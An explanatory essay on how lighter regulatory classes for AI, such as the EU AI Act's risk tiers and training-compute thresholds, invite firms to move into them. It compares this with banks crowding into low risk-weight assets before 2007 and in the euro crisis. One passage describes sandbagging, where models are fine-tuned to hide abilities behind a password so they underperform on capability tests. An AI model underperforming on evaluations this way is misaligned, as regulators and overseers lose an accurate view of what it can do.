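# How regulator-assigned safe categories distort AI developer behavior

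## What a safe category is and how it changes behavior

Most rules for artificial intelligence sort products, uses or firms into classes and impose duties, such as testing, documentation or incident reporting, on only some of those classes. A safe category is a class with lighter duties or none. A product may belong to it because it is explicitly exempt, is labeled low-risk, or falls below a threshold of size, cost or computing power. Membership is a legal status, and it can become a less reliable guide to how much harm a product can do once developers design products with the category in mind.

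Banks, carmakers and seed companies have all faced boundaries of this kind, and some of their responses have been documented over many years. The AI rules are newer, and most scholarship on how AI developers respond to them is prediction.

### Why regulators sort

One reason is a shortage of staff. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low*, describe agencies with growing remits and shrinking budgets, where low-risk firms and activities make up most of what they regulate. An agency that inspected everyone equally would spend most of its time on firms unlikely to hurt anybody. In AI, regulators are also short of expertise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect regulators' time, attention and technical competence to stay scarce even with unlimited funding.

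The European Union's official reason for sorting AI systems into risk classes is that the type and content of rules should match the intensity and scope of the risks (European Commission, *Recital 26*, in the preamble to the AI Act). Ebers (2024) accepts this principle in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that the technology industry association CCIA Europe supported, but criticizes how the Act applies it. Ebers argues that the Act's classes were mostly set from the top down, with limited empirical evidence and little case-by-case assessment.

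Firms also want to know in advance which rules bind them, and they can check a list or a number faster than they can interpret a general duty of care. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, narrowed the term "safety component" because providers could not tell whether their systems fell under the old definition. Under the new wording, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance are excluded. The new test is clearer, but it depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider determines.

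A rule can sort by use, by model or by developer. Texas's HB 1709, under consideration until March 2025, sorted by use. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected a person's access to jobs, credit, insurance and similar services. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, sorted by model. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit of training compute, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan would sort by developer, and they give a trigger of $1 billion in yearly spending on advanced AI research and development as an illustration. Compute and spending are measurable proxies for risk.

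The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems mostly by use and has a separate scheme for models. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk for systems. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, the marketing of apps that generate non-consensual intimate images. High-risk systems have the strictest duties short of a ban. A system is high-risk either because of its intended use, such as sorting job applications, or because it is part of a regulated product, as some tools for robot-assisted surgery are. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties, and the many remaining systems have none. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which other firms use to build systems. Models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, have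 further duties. Most obligations fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or model and places it on the market or puts it into service. Research and open-source work have exemptions of varying scope. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### How risk collects in the exempt class

A firm can save a lot of money by moving its AI system out of a class with burdensome duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act may cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17% to development costs. The Act's heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. These costs and fines give firms an incentive to get into a cheaper class while still obeying the letter of the law.

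1. The firm changes whatever is cheapest to change. It can relabel the product (an exam-grading tool becomes a general assistant that also happens to grade exams), redesign it (a human now signs off on each output), or relocate the work to a research team, an affiliate or another country.
2. Activity gathers in the safe category. Competitors that stay outside it carry costs that the movers have shed, so some of them follow.
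3. Supervisors collect little or no data there, because reporting is usually among the duties that the category lifts.
4. The average risk of the category rises while its label stays the same.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the official figures can then become. Three regulated products have risk scores of 4, 8 and 12, and three exempt products score 1 each. The maker of the product that scores 4 rewrites its description and moves it into the exempt class. The exempt average rises from 1 to 1.75, and the regulated average rises from 8 to 10 because that class has lost its lowest-risk product. No product has become more dangerous and total risk is still 27, but the risk that supervisors measure has dropped from 24 to 20. An agency that judged itself by measured risk would report an improvement. The missing 4 points are hidden risk, meaning risk that goes unmeasured or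 unreported because it sits in a safe category. If the firm also drops the safeguards that the old class required, total risk rises.

In law, regulatory arbitrage means changing the form or place of an activity to reduce its regulatory burden without changing its substance. A developer that removes a dangerous function to qualify for lighter regulation has changed the substance, as the legislature wanted, so this is not arbitrage. Adding its system to the exempt class does not make that class more dangerous.

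Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that risk categories mostly move harm to places where monitoring is weaker, and that firms learn to optimize for the category. Paz argues from complex systems theory and presents no data, so the paper cannot establish how often this happens or how much harm moves.

### The notch

Economists distinguish two kinds of break in a schedule of costs, kinks and notches. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) defines a kink as a change in the schedule's slope, so each unit past the kink costs more than each unit before it. At a notch, the level of cost jumps, so one small step adds a large cost. A compute threshold that triggers a whole set of duties is a notch.

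Let x be the compute used to train a model, measured in units of the threshold, so that the line sits at x = 1. Let x* be the amount the developer would choose if there were no rule. Stopping at the line when x* is higher means a weaker model and less profit, and the loss grows faster the further the developer has to come down:

loss from stopping at the line = a(x* − 1)²

The constant a measures how much money rides on compute. A developer that trains at x* instead keeps the full profit and pays a compliance cost C. It stops at the line whenever a(x* − 1)² is less than C, which is to say whenever

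x* < 1 + √(C/a)

In an invented example with a = €40 million and C = €10 million, the square root is 0.5, and every developer with x* between 1 and 1.5 stops at the threshold.

| Preferred compute x* | Profit lost by stopping at x = 1 | Cost of complying | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | none | trains at 0.8, unaffected |
| 1.2 | €1.6 million | €10 million | stops at the line |
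| 1.4 | €6.4 million | €10 million | stops at the line |
| 1.6 | €14.4 million | €10 million | trains at 1.6 and complies |

If thirty developers had preferred levels spread evenly between 0 and 3, five of them would end up exactly on the line, and the stretch from 1 to 1.5 would be empty. Economists call this pile-up bunching, an excess of firms or products just on the favorable side of a notch.

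The width of the affected range scales with the square root of the compliance cost C. Cutting C by three quarters, to €2.5 million, therefore only halves the range, which then runs from 1 to 1.25.

Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that researchers regularly find people just above a notch, where the simple theory predicts nobody, and find the excess spread out instead of in the spike the theory predicts. One would expect the same in AI, because a developer cannot tune a training run to the last operation, may leave a margin below the line to avoid crossing it by accident, and may want the more capable model for reasons the profit function leaves out.

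### Effort moves to whatever the rule does not count

The developer in the model has had only one input to adjust so far, but real developers have several, and a rule that counts training compute leaves the others unrestricted. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* warns that tying strict requirements to compute would give developers a strong incentive to respond, and notes that new methods may use compute differently or use less of it. Yew and colleagues describe some ways around such a rule, including distilling a small model from a large one (training it to imitate the large model's outputs) and spreading training over so many devices that the total compute is hard to add up. A developer can also let the finished model compute for longer on each question.

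Suppose, again with invented figures, that these other inputs recover three quarters of the profit lost by stopping at the line, after their own cost. The loss shrinks from 40(x* − 1)² to 10(x* − 1)², in millions of euros, and the highest x* at which a developer still stops at the threshold rises from 1.5 to 2. Take a developer that wanted x* = 1.9. Without these inputs, stopping would have cost it €32.4 million, so it would have paid the €10 million and complied. Now stopping costs €8.1 million, so it stays at the line. If profit follows capability, this developer ends up with a model nearly as capable as the one it first wanted, without the duties. Such substitutes weaken a threshold because more developers stay under it and because being under it is a less reliable sign of what a model can do.

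The substitutes already exist. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1 improves when it has more computing time per question. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They present this as a sign that training compute was becoming a less useful proxy. They do not suggest that OpenAI chose the method to avoid regulation, and the prospect of cheaper, better models is enough to explain the choice.

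A legislature could replace the proxy with a rule that regulates models that show dangerous abilities in tests, but developers could then avoid regulation by limiting what the tests reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the incentives of such a trigger perverse because a developer would do better not to investigate, analyze or disclose what its models can do, at a time when the public depends on developers for most of that knowledge. Yew and colleagues predict two milder forms of the same response. In "benchmark shopping", a developer reports only the tests on which its model looks modest, and in "sandbagging", it calibrates the model to underperform on them. Experiments have shown that sandbagging is feasible, since developers can fine-tune a model to hide an ability until a user enters a password, but they do not show that any firm has used it to stay out of a regulatory class.

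### Goodhart's boundary problem

The general problem comes from banking. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, Goodhart (2008) argued that effective regulation puts firms inside the regulated sector at a disadvantage to those just outside it, so business moves outside. Charles Goodhart was writing during the financial crisis and directed the point partly at his own proposal, made with Avinash Persaud, for capital requirements that tighten in booms.

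*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report that Goodhart co-wrote, develops this argument in detail. Effective rules lower the return on regulated business, so customers and capital move to substitutes. Regulated firms then open affiliates outside the regulated sector to earn the higher returns there. Before 2007, banks did this through conduits and structured investment vehicles, legally separate entities that held assets off the bank's balance sheet. According to the report, many supervisors had not fully grasped how much banks relied on these vehicles. Less is known about the unregulated sector, and its risk management may be worse. In a crisis, frightened creditors move their money from the unprotected sector to the protected one, which forces the weaker firms to sell assets at fire-sale prices.

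Something similar had happened in Britain a generation earlier. Constraints on the main banks, only some of them regulatory, had left much property lending to "fringe banks" outside the framework of controls. When the property market collapsed in autumn 1973, the fringe banks collapsed too. The state turned out to be unwilling to ignore the risks these exempt banks had held. The Bank of England organized a rescue of the sounder ones, and the Banking Act of 1979 then extended the regulatory boundary to cover all banks.

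How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. Activity moves to the exempt side because of a cost difference alone, and AI rules create one. Its sudden return depends on depositors and creditors who can withdraw money overnight, and AI developers have no obvious equivalent. Supervisors' ignorance of the exempt side isn't specific to finance, so it could also occur in AI.

The report suggests that if regulated firms don't try to get around a rule, the rule may be ineffective.

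### Avoision and its three tiers

Avoision is conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Yew and colleagues apply the term to the AI Act, and they list a strategy only if it complies with the Act's text, runs against its intent, and makes economic sense compared with ordinary compliance. They sort the strategies into three tiers by how much of the Act still applies to a firm that uses them successfully.

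| Tier | What the firm tries to do | Earlier case from another field | Predicted form under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | leave the law's reach altogether | seed producers used radiation and chemicals to breed crops similar to genetically modified ones but outside the EU's definition | place a human or a simple rule-based program between the AI and its effect, and argue that no "AI system" is at work |
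| Exemptions | stay in reach but qualify for a carve-out | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a whaling exemption for research | structure commercial work as research, or release a model as "open source" while withholding what others need to use it |
| Categories | accept the law but land in a lighter class | Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck and escape stricter US environmental rules for passenger cars | market an education product as a general-purpose model, or keep training compute under the systemic-risk line |

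The category tier also covers the roles the Act assigns. A deployer, an organization that uses a system under its own authority, takes on a provider's obligations if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Yew and colleagues expect some deployers to steer a system with prompts instead of retraining it, because retraining looks more like a substantial modification even when both produce the same behavior.

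The third column lists cases that happened, while the fourth lists hypotheses. Yew and colleagues write that the Act was still new, firms were still working out their response, and little documentation of avoision under it yet existed, so they rely on precedents from elsewhere. They add that courts had not interpreted the Act and might rule some of the strategies out. The taxonomy is best read as a list of openings in the Act's text, since it cannot show how many firms have used them. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed to the end of 2027 and beyond, many firms have not yet had to choose whether to do so.

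### Telling distortion from ordinary choice

A developer may keep a model small to stay under a regulatory threshold, or because small models are cheap to run. A hiring tool may leave the decision to a recruiter because the law exempts tools that only advise, or because recruiters insist on deciding. We can't tell which reason applies from the product alone, so showing distortion requires other evidence, of which four kinds are useful.

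Bunching is the most direct evidence that a threshold changes behavior. If products pile up just under a threshold and thin out above it, and no such pattern appears at neighboring values where no rule applies, the threshold is probably the cause. The usual method estimates what the distribution would have looked like without the threshold and counts the excess just below it. This can overstate the effect. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that standard techniques overestimated bunching among charities, partly because an organization's size this year depends on its size last year. The method also needs many observations, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, which do not always disclose how much compute they use. Chip models, banks and small firms therefore provide better data for this method than frontier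 AI models do.

When data are scarce, timing can help show whether developers are responding to a rule. A response should begin after lawmakers announce the rule, change when they move the category's boundary, and be absent among developers the rule doesn't cover. But timing alone is weak evidence. OpenAI released o1 in the same month as the veto of SB 1047, and a hurried reader could wrongly take that as enough to show a connection.

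Commercial reasons are harder to find when a firm rewrites a product's description but leaves the software, the customers and the effect on the people concerned unchanged. The same is true when a firm sells one product under different descriptions in places with different rules. To check whether only the description changed, an investigator has to compare the product before and after, which may require access that supervisors lack because the product is exempt.

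Later losses in the exempt class are the most harmful kind of evidence to wait for, and they are hard to interpret. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, gives two reasons why exempt small firms may cause more than their share of harm: they take fewer precautions because no rule requires them, and the exemption draws harmful activity toward them. Only the second involves migration, but either could produce a high accident rate among exempt firms. Such a rate is therefore evidence of distortion mainly when records show that the activity moved to those firms after the rule took effect.

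### The defense of boundaries

Any rule that doesn't cover everyone has a boundary, so having one is not in itself a reason to object to a particular law. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* considers the two ways to avoid a boundary, regulating every financial institution alike or regulating none, and rejects both as unworkable.

Broadening a law to shrink the safe category also has drawbacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the Texas bill as covering so many minor decisions that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to complete an impact assessment for the algorithm that chose who saw the ad. Yew and colleagues concede that loopholes may be inherent in written law and that exploiting them sometimes produces useful innovation.

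Some bunching is intended. The financial report proposes closer supervision for hedge funds above a certain size and expects most funds to stay below it. It considers this a good outcome because a small fund can fail without taking a market down with it. For hedge funds, size is nearly the same thing as the danger. Bunching below a compute threshold is similarly good only to the extent that a model just under the threshold is less dangerous than the one its developer would otherwise have built.

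The remaining choices are where to put the edge of the safe category and how steep to make it. The report recommends putting it where customers and firms cannot easily substitute one side for the other, and using a ladder of responses rather than a single trigger. In the invented example above, a ladder might split the €10 million into four steps of €2.5 million, at x = 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Developers would then bunch at four places instead of one. More of them would hold back, because the affected range would be a quarter-unit above each step, or one full unit in total, compared with half a unit under the single trigger. But none would hold back by more than 0.25, and the range of developers that stop at the first step and so escape every duty would be half as wide.

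## Bank capital rules: mortgage securities and government bonds labelled low-risk

Bank supervisors have sorted assets by risk since 1988, and banks' response is the best-documented case of firms crowding into a category that regulators labelled safe. A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Most bankers consider capital more expensive than borrowed money, so they have reason to prefer assets for which the rules require little of it.

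### What each class of asset costs in capital

The first international standard, Basel I, came from the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from the main financial centers. The BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, publishes the text. Under Basel I every asset has a risk weight, the percentage of its value that counts when a bank works out its required capital:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × exposure

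| $100 held as | Risk weight | Required capital | Amount that $8 of capital supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate loan | 100% | $8.00 | $100 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $4.00 | $200 |
| Securitization tranche rated AAA (US rule of 2001) | 20% | $1.60 | $500 |
| Bond of an OECD government | 0% | $0.00 | no limit |

The committee used only five weights, called them broad-brush, and warned banks not to use them in place of commercial judgment when pricing assets. It halved the capital charge on mortgages because home loans had "a very low record of loss in most countries". Diplomacy partly determined which governments got the zero weight. The committee had considered simply separating a bank's own country from all foreign ones, but banks objected, and the member states of the European Community wanted claims on all their governments treated alike. The committee chose membership of the OECD,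 a group of mostly rich industrial countries, as the main test. Greece was a member, so its government bonds got the same weight as West Germany's.

### Turning loans into rated securities

In a securitization, a bank pools loans and sells claims on the pool in slices, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after those below it have lost all their value. In November 2001 four American agencies, the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, tied the capital charge on a tranche to its credit rating. Their *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001) gave tranches rated AAA or AA a risk weight of 20%, those rated A 50%, BBB 100% and BB 200%. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies Adopt Recourse, Direct Credit Substitutes and Residual Interests Final Rule* (2001), the rule took effect on 1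 January 2002. Banks could immediately adopt any provision that lowered their capital requirement, and could wait until the end of 2002 to apply those that raised it on existing deals.

Suppose a bank securitized $100 of mortgages, with a hypothetical split of $92 in AAA securities, $5 in a BBB tranche and $3 in an unrated first-loss piece. The mortgages required $4 of capital. The AAA securities would require $1.47 and the BBB tranche $0.40. The first-loss piece would require the full $3, because the rule required a dollar of capital for each dollar of such a leftover claim. A bank that kept all three pieces would need $4.87, more than it needed for the mortgages.

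Securitization benefited a bank when investors outside the banking system bought the two lower tranches. The bank could then hold the $92 of AAA securities with $1.47 of capital, compared with $3.68 for $92 of whole mortgages or $7.36 for $92 of corporate loans. Regulators partly intended this, since a senior tranche with real protection beneath it is safer than the underlying loans. The lower requirement became a distortion when the AAA rating was wrong or the risk returned to the bank.

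The regulators had warnings about both. Some commenters on the draft objected that rating agencies have a conflict of interest because the bank pays for the rating. The regulators replied that investors also relied on ratings and would keep the rating agencies honest. To discourage banks from shopping for a favorable rating, they required a bank to use the lowest rating a traded tranche had received. They also noted that banks were already devising instruments that "nominally fit into a particular risk-weight category" while carrying more risk than the weight implied. They kept the power to change the weight case by case.

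### Conduits and the guarantee that cost almost nothing

Risk returned to banks through vehicles called conduits, which bought loans and securities that typically ran for three to five years. Conduits paid for these by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually fell due within 30 days, and sold new paper to repay the old. Money market funds bought the paper because a bank backed it.

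The capital charge depended on which of several forms the bank's guarantee took. Under a credit guarantee, the bank promised to pay off the paper whatever happened to the conduit's assets, so regulators charged full capital, as if the bank held the assets directly. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators treated this as covering a temporary shortage of cash and charged no capital for it until 2004.

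Basel I created this gap by counting a bank's lending commitments at half their amount if they ran longer than one year and at zero otherwise. The Basel Committee described maturity as a rough proxy for risk. A bank that promised to lend a company $100 needed $4 of capital if the promise ran for thirteen months and none if it ran for twelve.

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) explain in *Securitization without risk transfer* how banks used liquidity guarantees, which required less capital, to give investors the protection of credit guarantees. Contracts defined default by slow-moving indicators, such as a downgrade below investment grade or a delinquency rate above a set level. The commercial paper matured within days or weeks, so investors who heard bad news could take their money at the next maturity date, long before the assets counted as in default, and the bank had to pay them in full.

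In July 2004 American regulators set the capital charge for liquidity guarantees at one tenth of the normal amount. A bank that guaranteed $100 of corporate loans in a conduit needed $0.80 of capital, compared with $8 if it held the loans itself. This discount applied on top of the one for AAA securities, so guaranteeing $100 of those in a conduit required a tenth of $1.60, or $0.16.

Asset-backed commercial paper grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, more than the stock of US Treasury bills. Acharya and colleagues collected reports from the credit-rating agency Moody's on all the conduits (the entities that issue this paper) it rated between 2001 and 2009, which they say was effectively all of them. In January 2007 there were 301 conduits. Commercial banks sponsored about three quarters of them by value, and liquidity guarantees covered 61% of the paper.

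### Did capital rules cause it?

Acharya and colleagues tested whether banks used conduits to save capital by following 126 American and European banks with assets above $50 billion from 2000 to 2006. If so, the banks shortest of capital should have used conduits most. The official capital ratio was a poor way to identify those banks because conduits were designed to keep that ratio high. They therefore also used the ratio of equity to total assets, which ignores risk weights.

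Banks with lower equity ratios had more liquidity-guaranteed paper relative to their equity. If a bank's equity ratio was one standard deviation (2.6 percentage points) higher, its liquidity-guaranteed paper was smaller by about 10% of its equity, compared with an average of 25% of equity. The official ratio had only a weak, statistically insignificant relation to the amount of this paper. The same test showed no relation for conduits with credit guarantees, which saved no capital. That null result matters most because the two guarantees protected investors almost equally and differed mainly in how much capital regulators required.

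Some of the correlation could be an accounting effect. Many European banks had to count conduit assets in their accounts once they adopted new international standards, and a larger asset total lowers the equity ratio even if equity does not change. The correlation was smaller but still present when Acharya and colleagues compared changes in conduit use with changes in the ratio a year earlier.

Differences in the rules also suggest that banks used conduits to save capital. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits. In the United States, growth stopped in late 2001, when the collapse of the energy company Enron led accounting authorities to review off-balance-sheet vehicles, and resumed after the lenient decision of 2004. Commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper then rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July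 2007. Mortgage lenders and structured finance companies, which faced looser capital rules, had no such rise. Two countries are a small control group, and credit was booming after 2004 anyway, but a boom alone wouldn't explain why the growth came in the type of guarantee that saved capital.

Acharya and colleagues estimate that conduits earned banks only about 0.10% a year on the assets, from fees such as Deutsche Bank's €6 million on €6.3 billion of commitments. If shareholders want a return five percentage points higher than lenders do, holding 8% capital would have cost an extra 0.40% a year, and the business would have lost 0.30%. This assumes assets with a risk weight of 100%. For AAA securities at the American weight of 20%, capital would have cost 0.08%, and the conduit would still have broken even. The estimate is therefore stronger for conduits holding ordinary loans than for those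 holding highly rated securities.

### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight commercial paper rose from 0.10 to 1.50 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's policy rate. Investors declined to renew their holdings, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion.

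Hardly any outside investors in the commercial paper lost money. By the end of 2008, no paper with a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted, and only 2.5% of all the paper outstanding in July 2007 had. The banks had to take the assets back at full value. Acharya and colleagues had no data on how much value the assets then lost, so they assumed 5% to 15%, which gives losses of $68 billion to $204 billion for the sponsors and $2 billion to $5 billion for outside investors. Because these totals rest on that assumption, they are much less certain than the finding that sponsors bore nearly all the losses.

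Investors drew a similar conclusion within days. Among 88 listed banks, the share price of a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more over three days than that of a bank with no conduits. No such difference had appeared in the previous seven months.

The danger varied widely between banks, which an industry average would barely have shown. The thirty largest sponsors would have needed $69 billion more capital, only about 6% of what they had, if the rules had required the full 8% against conduit assets. But Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had $1.3 billion of capital and $12.5 billion in conduits. It needed a rescue on 17 August, eight days after the run began.

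### Zero-weighted government debt

Banks did not need to design anything to get a low risk weight on government bonds, because European Union law gave a zero weight to the debt of every member state in its own currency. For years investors also treated this debt as nearly riskless. Between 2001 and 2006, the daily returns on Greek and German bonds had a correlation of 0.99. When investors began to doubt Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, yields on those countries' bonds rose, but the weight stayed at zero. A bank short of capital could then buy the highest-yielding bonds to raise its income without raising its capital requirement.

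Acharya and Steffen (2014), in *The “Greatest” Carry Trade Ever?*, argue that many banks did so. In a carry trade, an investor borrows short-term at a low rate, buys an asset with a higher yield and keeps the difference for as long as prices hold. They studied the listed banks in Europe's official stress tests, which published each bank's government bond holdings on five dates between March 2010 and June 2012.

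| Holdings, € billion | Italian bonds, March 2010 | Italian bonds, Dec. 2010 | Spanish bonds, March 2010 | Spanish bonds, Dec. 2010 | German and French bonds, March 2010 | German and French bonds, Dec. 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks in the five troubled countries | 154.6 | 171.2 | 148.6 | 163.2 | 33.9 | 28.9 |
| Other euro-area banks | 75.6 | 97.7 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 142.4 | 262.1 |
| EU banks outside the euro area | 12.1 | 27.3 | 6.5 | 12.6 | 105.1 | 110.9 |

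All three groups added Italian and Spanish debt while its yields were rising relative to Germany's. The evidence from the other euro-area banks is weaker than it looks, because their reported holdings of German and French debt also rose by more than 80%. The evidence from banks outside the euro area is stronger, because their Italian and Spanish holdings roughly doubled while their German and French holdings rose by 6%.

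Holdings are known for only five dates, so Acharya and Steffen also used daily share prices from 2007 to mid-2013. If a bank owns a lot of Italian bonds, its shares should fall when Italian bonds fall. They found that a 1% drop in an index of the five countries' bonds went with a drop of about 0.36% in European bank shares, after allowing for the stock market and other influences. The drop was 0.43% for banks in the five countries, 0.41% for other euro-area banks and 0.17% for banks outside the euro area. Large banks, banks with little capital and banks that relied on short-term borrowing were more exposed.

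As a check, they ran the test on American banks and found no link to the five countries' bonds. They attribute this partly to capital rules, writing that American banks had to hold capital against such debt. But Basel I gave a zero risk weight to the debt of all OECD governments, and American commercial banks were still under Basel I in 2007. The comparison shows that the exposure was European, but not whether the risk weight was the reason.

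European banks lost 40% of their market value on average during 2011, and Greece restructured about €200 billion of debt in early 2012. Acharya and Steffen's *Online Appendix for “The Greatest Carry Trade Ever?”* (2014) describes two banks from outside the five countries, the Franco-Belgian lender Dexia and Bank of Cyprus, that had invested heavily in the trade and eventually failed. When such a trade goes wrong, a bank can end up selling bonds at a loss and paying more to borrow, with fewer good assets to offer as collateral.

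### Silicon Valley Bank and a risk the weights left out

Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 with a portfolio that had almost no default risk. Its deposits had tripled, from about $62 billion at the end of 2019 to $189 billion two years later, and it had put much of the money into long-term, government-backed mortgage securities. The Federal Reserve then raised interest rates from near zero to above 4.5%.

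A bond with a fixed coupon loses value when interest rates rise, however reliable the borrower is. If a ten-year bond costs $100 and pays 1.5% a year, and the market rate then rises to 4%, a buyer will pay only about $80 for it. A bank that can hold the bond for ten years still gets the full $100 back, but a bank whose depositors want their money today has to sell it for about $80.

At the end of 2022 the bank held about $91 billion of securities that it intended to keep to maturity, but their market value was about $76 billion. The loss nearly equaled the bank's $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules let the bank leave this loss off its balance sheet, and its main capital ratio was a comfortable 12%. Even if all these securities had carried the 20% weight that applies to bonds backed by the mortgage agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the 8% formula would have required only $1.5 billion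 of capital against them. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of other bonds, and customers withdrew $42 billion the next day.

The 1988 committee knew of this gap. The text the BIS publishes lists interest-rate risk among the risks that the weights did not cover. The committee had considered an extra charge on fixed-rate government securities and let each country decide whether to apply a low weight, such as 10% or 20%, or none. All members agreed that the subject needed more study.

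Silicon Valley Bank was also in a second safe category, based on its size. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* notes that the bank fell below the size at which the Federal Reserve applies its strictest scrutiny, although its failure turned out to threaten the wider system. The bank could therefore keep unrealized losses out of its regulatory capital, even on bonds it was willing to sell.

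It is doubtful that the low weights caused the purchases. A bank that receives $127 billion of new deposits in two years has to put them somewhere, and a cautious treasurer would ordinarily choose government-backed bonds. The failure is therefore little evidence that the safe category changed anyone's behavior, though it is good evidence that such a category can hide a risk.

### Manufacturing the label and crowding under it

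Conduits and government bonds illustrate two different mechanisms. Banks designed the conduit guarantees by starting with a risk they already wanted to take and changing its legal form until it qualified for a low capital requirement. This is regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense, because the economic substance stayed the same. With Italian bonds, banks crowded into an existing category. Bonds in that category carried the same low-risk label despite differing in risk, so banks had a reason to choose those with the highest yields.

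Manufacturing and crowding also call for different remedies. A supervisor can counter manufacturing by checking who would bear the losses if the assets went bad and setting capital requirements accordingly, as Spain and Portugal did. That doesn't help with crowding into Italian government bonds, because those bonds are what they appear to be. Crowding calls for a more accurate label or a limit on how much of any one asset a bank can hold.

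It is also harder to notice from inside. The conduit contracts had to be written deliberately, and Moody's advertised their capital advantage in a guide to the market. But Silicon Valley Bank didn't have to evade any rule to end up with a portfolio whose main risk the risk weights did not measure.

AAA mortgage securities involved both mechanisms. Banks designed them to earn the rating, and other banks bought them because the rating lowered the amount of capital required to hold them.

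### Other explanations

Apart from the capital rules, large banks may have taken these risks because they and their creditors expected a government rescue. That expectation probably encouraged all kinds of borrowing, as Acharya and colleagues say. But it doesn't explain why thinly capitalized banks favored liquidity guarantees and showed no preference for credit guarantees, since a rescue would have covered both.

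Whether a bank expects to survive matters more in the case of government bonds. An Italian bank is likely to fail if Italy defaults, whatever it owns, so its shareholders lose little by betting on Italy. Acharya and Steffen find that banks with less capital had larger exposures mainly in the five troubled countries, which fits such a gamble. In other countries, exposure was larger among big banks and those with a high share of risk-weighted assets, which Acharya and Steffen interpret as a sign that banks were trying to save capital.

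Inflated credit ratings are a serious alternative explanation for why banks bought the mortgage securities. If banks believed that AAA meant safe, they would have bought them at any capital charge. Prices of AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, later fell by as much as 60%, so the ratings certainly misled some investors. Under the 2001 rule, a security's risk weight depended on its rating, so the effects of the rating and the capital charge are nearly impossible to separate for securities on a bank's own books. They can be separated for conduits, because the capital charge varied with the form of the guarantee.

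Governments may also have pressed their banks to buy domestic debt. That can't explain why British or Swedish banks bought Italian bonds in 2010, but it is more plausible for 2012, when foreign banks were selling and banks in the five countries were buying. Italian banks added about €36 billion of Italian bonds in the first half of that year. Acharya and Steffen found that bailed-out banks had greater exposure judging by share prices, but the data on actual holdings did not show that they bought more than other banks. Cheap central bank loans are another explanation. The European Central Bank had just lent banks about €1 trillion for three years at an initial rate of 1%, and nearly four fifths of the bonds Italian banks added matured within three years.

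The case that capital rules shaped behavior is therefore strong for conduits and moderate for government bonds. Every bank in the EU had the same zero risk weight for government bonds, so there was no country with a different rule to compare with, as there was for conduits with Spain and Portugal.

### Would one flat ratio be better?

If risk weights encourage this, regulators could drop them and require the same capital for every asset. An opinion piece for the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, recommends roughly this. It argues that when one committee sets criteria for the whole world, any mistake spreads everywhere. It also cites the view of Andy Haldane, then at the Bank of England, that unweighted capital ratios predict risk at least as well as weighted ones.

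The standard reply predates the risk weights. Koehn and Santomero (1980), in *Regulation of Bank Capital and Portfolio Risk*, modeled a bank that chooses among assets with different risks and returns under a single capital ratio. When the regulator raises the ratio, the bank can borrow less, so its return falls. It can recover some of that return by moving into riskier assets. A cautious bank still becomes safer, but a bold one may become more likely to fail. This result is theoretical, and how often a higher ratio makes failure more likely depends on how much risk real bankers will tolerate.

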